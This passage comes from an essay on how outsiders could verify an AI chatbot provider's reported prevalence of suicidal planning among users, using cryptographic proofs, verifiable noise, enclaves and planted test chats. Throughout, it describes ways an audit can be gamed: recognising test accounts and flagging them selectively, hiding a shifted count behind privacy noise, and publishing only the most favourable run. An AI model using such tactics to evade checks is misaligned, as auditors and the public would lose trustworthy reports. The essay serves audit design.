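A hundred GPUs could produce either set of proofs in about a day or less. At Solberg's price, the Sable proofs would cost about $6,400. Scaramuzza and colleagues, who tested much smaller models, similarly recommend full proofs for audits on demand. For continuous services, they describe methods that need less computation, such as proving only a random sample of replies.

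Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding makes results hard to reproduce exactly. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song objects that such proofs cover the whole-number version, not the model a company runs. This matters less for a count, because the provider could make the whole-number version its official classifier and measure that version's error rates. According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof also covers only one token of output, but a classifier needs only one token to answer yes or no.

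Neither system can yet prove a prevalence estimate. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so its proofs could leak information about the chats. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but it is meant for someone who already knows the prompt. A provider would also need to hide the chat, connect it to the root of the logs, add up the labels and prove that it generated the noise honestly. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, formally checked protocol and working code all match, so a verifier can't rely on mathematics alone.

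### Noise as an alibi

Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest provider could deliberately shift a differentially private count and blame the random noise. A provider couldn't reveal the noise to prove it was honest, because anyone could then subtract the noise from the published count and recover the exact one.

At ε = 1, Laplace noise changes a count by more than 14 users only about once in a million times, so a provider couldn't plausibly blame it for a large error in a national count of 1,500. That explanation is much more plausible in a region with 5,000 users and seven or eight cases. At ε = 0.1, correctly generated noise would bring that count to zero or below about a quarter of the time, so a provider could publish zero to hide an embarrassing regional count without looking suspicious.

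Biswas and Cormode's solution combines secret and public randomness. In outline, the provider commits to a series of secret coin flips. The provider and the verifier then generate the same number of public flips, using a method that neither can rig. Wherever a public flip is heads, they reverse the corresponding secret flip. The noise is the total number of heads after these reversals, minus the number expected by chance. The provider can't choose the noise because it committed to its flips before seeing the public ones, and the verifier can't work it out because the provider's flips stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the provider added exactly this noise to its count.

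With 400 coins, the noise would have a standard deviation of 10 users, and the result would easily satisfy ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶. This noise is about seven times what the Laplace mechanism adds, but still small compared with a sampling error of 39 users for a sample of a million.

VerDP, an earlier system from 2015, handles a wider range of queries. It accepts a query only if it can certify that the result will be differentially private, and then proves in zero knowledge that it ran the query correctly. An enclave can also generate the noise, as Google's already does, and a verifier who trusts the hardware and has checked the code can trust that noise.

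All these methods apply only to the numbers the provider feeds into them. If the provider left out half the cases beforehand, it could still prove that it had added the noise correctly, even though the count was wrong.

### Testing the classifier with scripted chats

An outside auditor can test a classifier by writing chats that it should flag. Suppose the auditor plants 1,000 chats on the live service, each describing a suicide plan. After the provider commits to its labels, the auditor identifies the test chats, and the provider must reveal their labels. This exposes no users, because the auditor wrote the chats. If the classifier flagged 870, its sensitivity on these chats is 87%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

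The test doesn't measure false positives on real chats. At a true prevalence of 0.15%, a classifier with 87% sensitivity would flag 0.14% of users if its specificity were 99.99% and 0.23% if it were 99.9%. In both cases, the auditor would see about 870 flags out of 1,000 in the test.

Harmless scripts would help only a little. If the classifier flagged none of 3,000 such scripts, the auditor could conclude that its false positive rate on them was probably below 0.1%. But the rate could be higher on real chats, because users discuss song lyrics, crime novels and their jobs on crisis lines in ways that an auditor might not think to include.

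An auditor with access to the attested classifier could run the scripts through it directly. Planting the scripts on the live service would also test whether the provider logs such chats and whether an earlier filter removes them. But if the provider samples one user in 800, its sample would normally include only one or two of the 1,000 planted users. The provider would have to label the rest separately, and the auditor would have to make sure none of the planted users remained in the published count.

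The provider might also recognise the tests. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. A chatbot company could look for new accounts, unusual payment details or chats with similar wording. If its classifier caught half of real cases, but the company recognised 60% of the test accounts and flagged them all, the auditor would measure a sensitivity of 80% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5).

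Auditors could make tests harder to recognise by recruiting volunteers with ordinary, long-standing accounts. But a provider might then alert a volunteer's parent or emergency contact, or keep a false record that the volunteer was suicidal. Even then, neither the auditor nor the provider could prove how many tests the provider had recognised.

Outsiders have already planted text on live AI services for a different purpose. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of those providers. Moore's method detects a leak when somebody uses a secret, so it didn't need the providers to report anything, but measuring a classifier's sensitivity does require the provider to report results.

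### What a valid proof leaves open

A flawless proof would certify how many chats a classifier flagged, not how many people were suicidal. Correcting for the classifier's errors would still require people to read many ordinary chats.

A provider could use cryptography to prove that its classifier achieved certain error rates on a set of labelled chats without publishing the chats. The verifier would still have to trust that the set resembled real traffic and that the labellers had judged the chats well. Independent clinicians could label chats from users who had agreed to share them, and report how often they disagreed with each other. If two qualified panels disagreed, a cryptographic proof could not settle which was right.

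Definitions are a similar problem. A signed report could show whether the provider counted only specific plans or any wish to die, but not which of these should be called "suicidal planning". A verifier could ask for estimates under several definitions, so that readers could see how much the result depended on the definition.

### Results that never appear

A provider could run an honest count many times and publish only the result it liked best. Repeating the same count on new samples wouldn't lower the estimate much. With a million users per sample, the lowest of ten estimates would typically be about 4% below the true share. Changing the wording of the question could shift the estimate far more.

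To prevent this, the provider could register every question in a public log before running it, and the enclave could post each result there directly. Schnabl and colleagues' design sends the audit result to such a log. An enclave's operator can always switch it off before it finishes, so readers should treat a registered question without a result as a failed check.

This works only for counts run inside the enclave. If the provider can read the chats anyway, it could try ten wordings on its own servers and register the one that gave the lowest number. It is safer for an outsider to choose the question after the provider has committed to the logs. The outsider could also ask the same question every month, so that a missing month would be obvious.

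### One protocol from start to finish

The steps below combine these tools. The last column covers each step's use in checking a provider's prevalence estimate, though some steps have been used in other settings.

| Step | Closest existing example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The provider gives users signed receipts and publishes a root for the week's chats | The signed list of file hashes in Agentic Witnessing | Never tried for chats |
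| An outsider then chooses the definition and the question | Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which outsiders chose questions but Anthropic made no commitment to its logs | Deployed in part |
| An enclave checks the chats against the root and draws a random sample, using a public random number generated after the root | Random spot checks in AFTUNE | Never tried for chats |
| The enclave labels the sample with a classifier and question that its signed report covers | Attestable Audits | Prototyped on benchmarks |
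| The enclave adds noise | Google's analytics system | Deployed |
| The provider proves a random selection of labels in zero knowledge | FlashProve | Prototyped, but not with hidden chats |
| Randomly chosen users check their receipts, and an auditor checks that random accounts are real | None | Never tried |
| An auditor reveals planted chats and checks their labels | Moore's fake secrets | Never tried for a prevalence estimate |
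| Clinicians measure the classifier's errors on chats that users agreed to share | The study of the mental health chatbot Ash | Deployed on a small scale |
| The enclave posts every result in a public log | Attestable Audits | Prototyped on benchmarks |

The order of these steps matters. If the provider knew the random number before it published the root, it could arrange the chats so that the sample missed the cases. If the auditor revealed the planted chats before the provider had committed to its labels, the provider could change those labels.

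The zero-knowledge step is optional for a verifier who trusts the enclave. Its main advantage is that someone who broke into the hardware still couldn't produce valid proofs of false labels. It wouldn't protect the chats from that intruder, though, because the enclave has to decrypt them to classify them.

Receipts look like the easiest untried step to start with. Hashing a week's chats would take almost no computing compared with answering them, and a provider could do it without an enclave. A panel of 4,000 users would be about four times the size of the RAND survey of young people. The difficult part would be recruiting the panel at random, including people in crisis that week, and giving members software that the provider didn't write.
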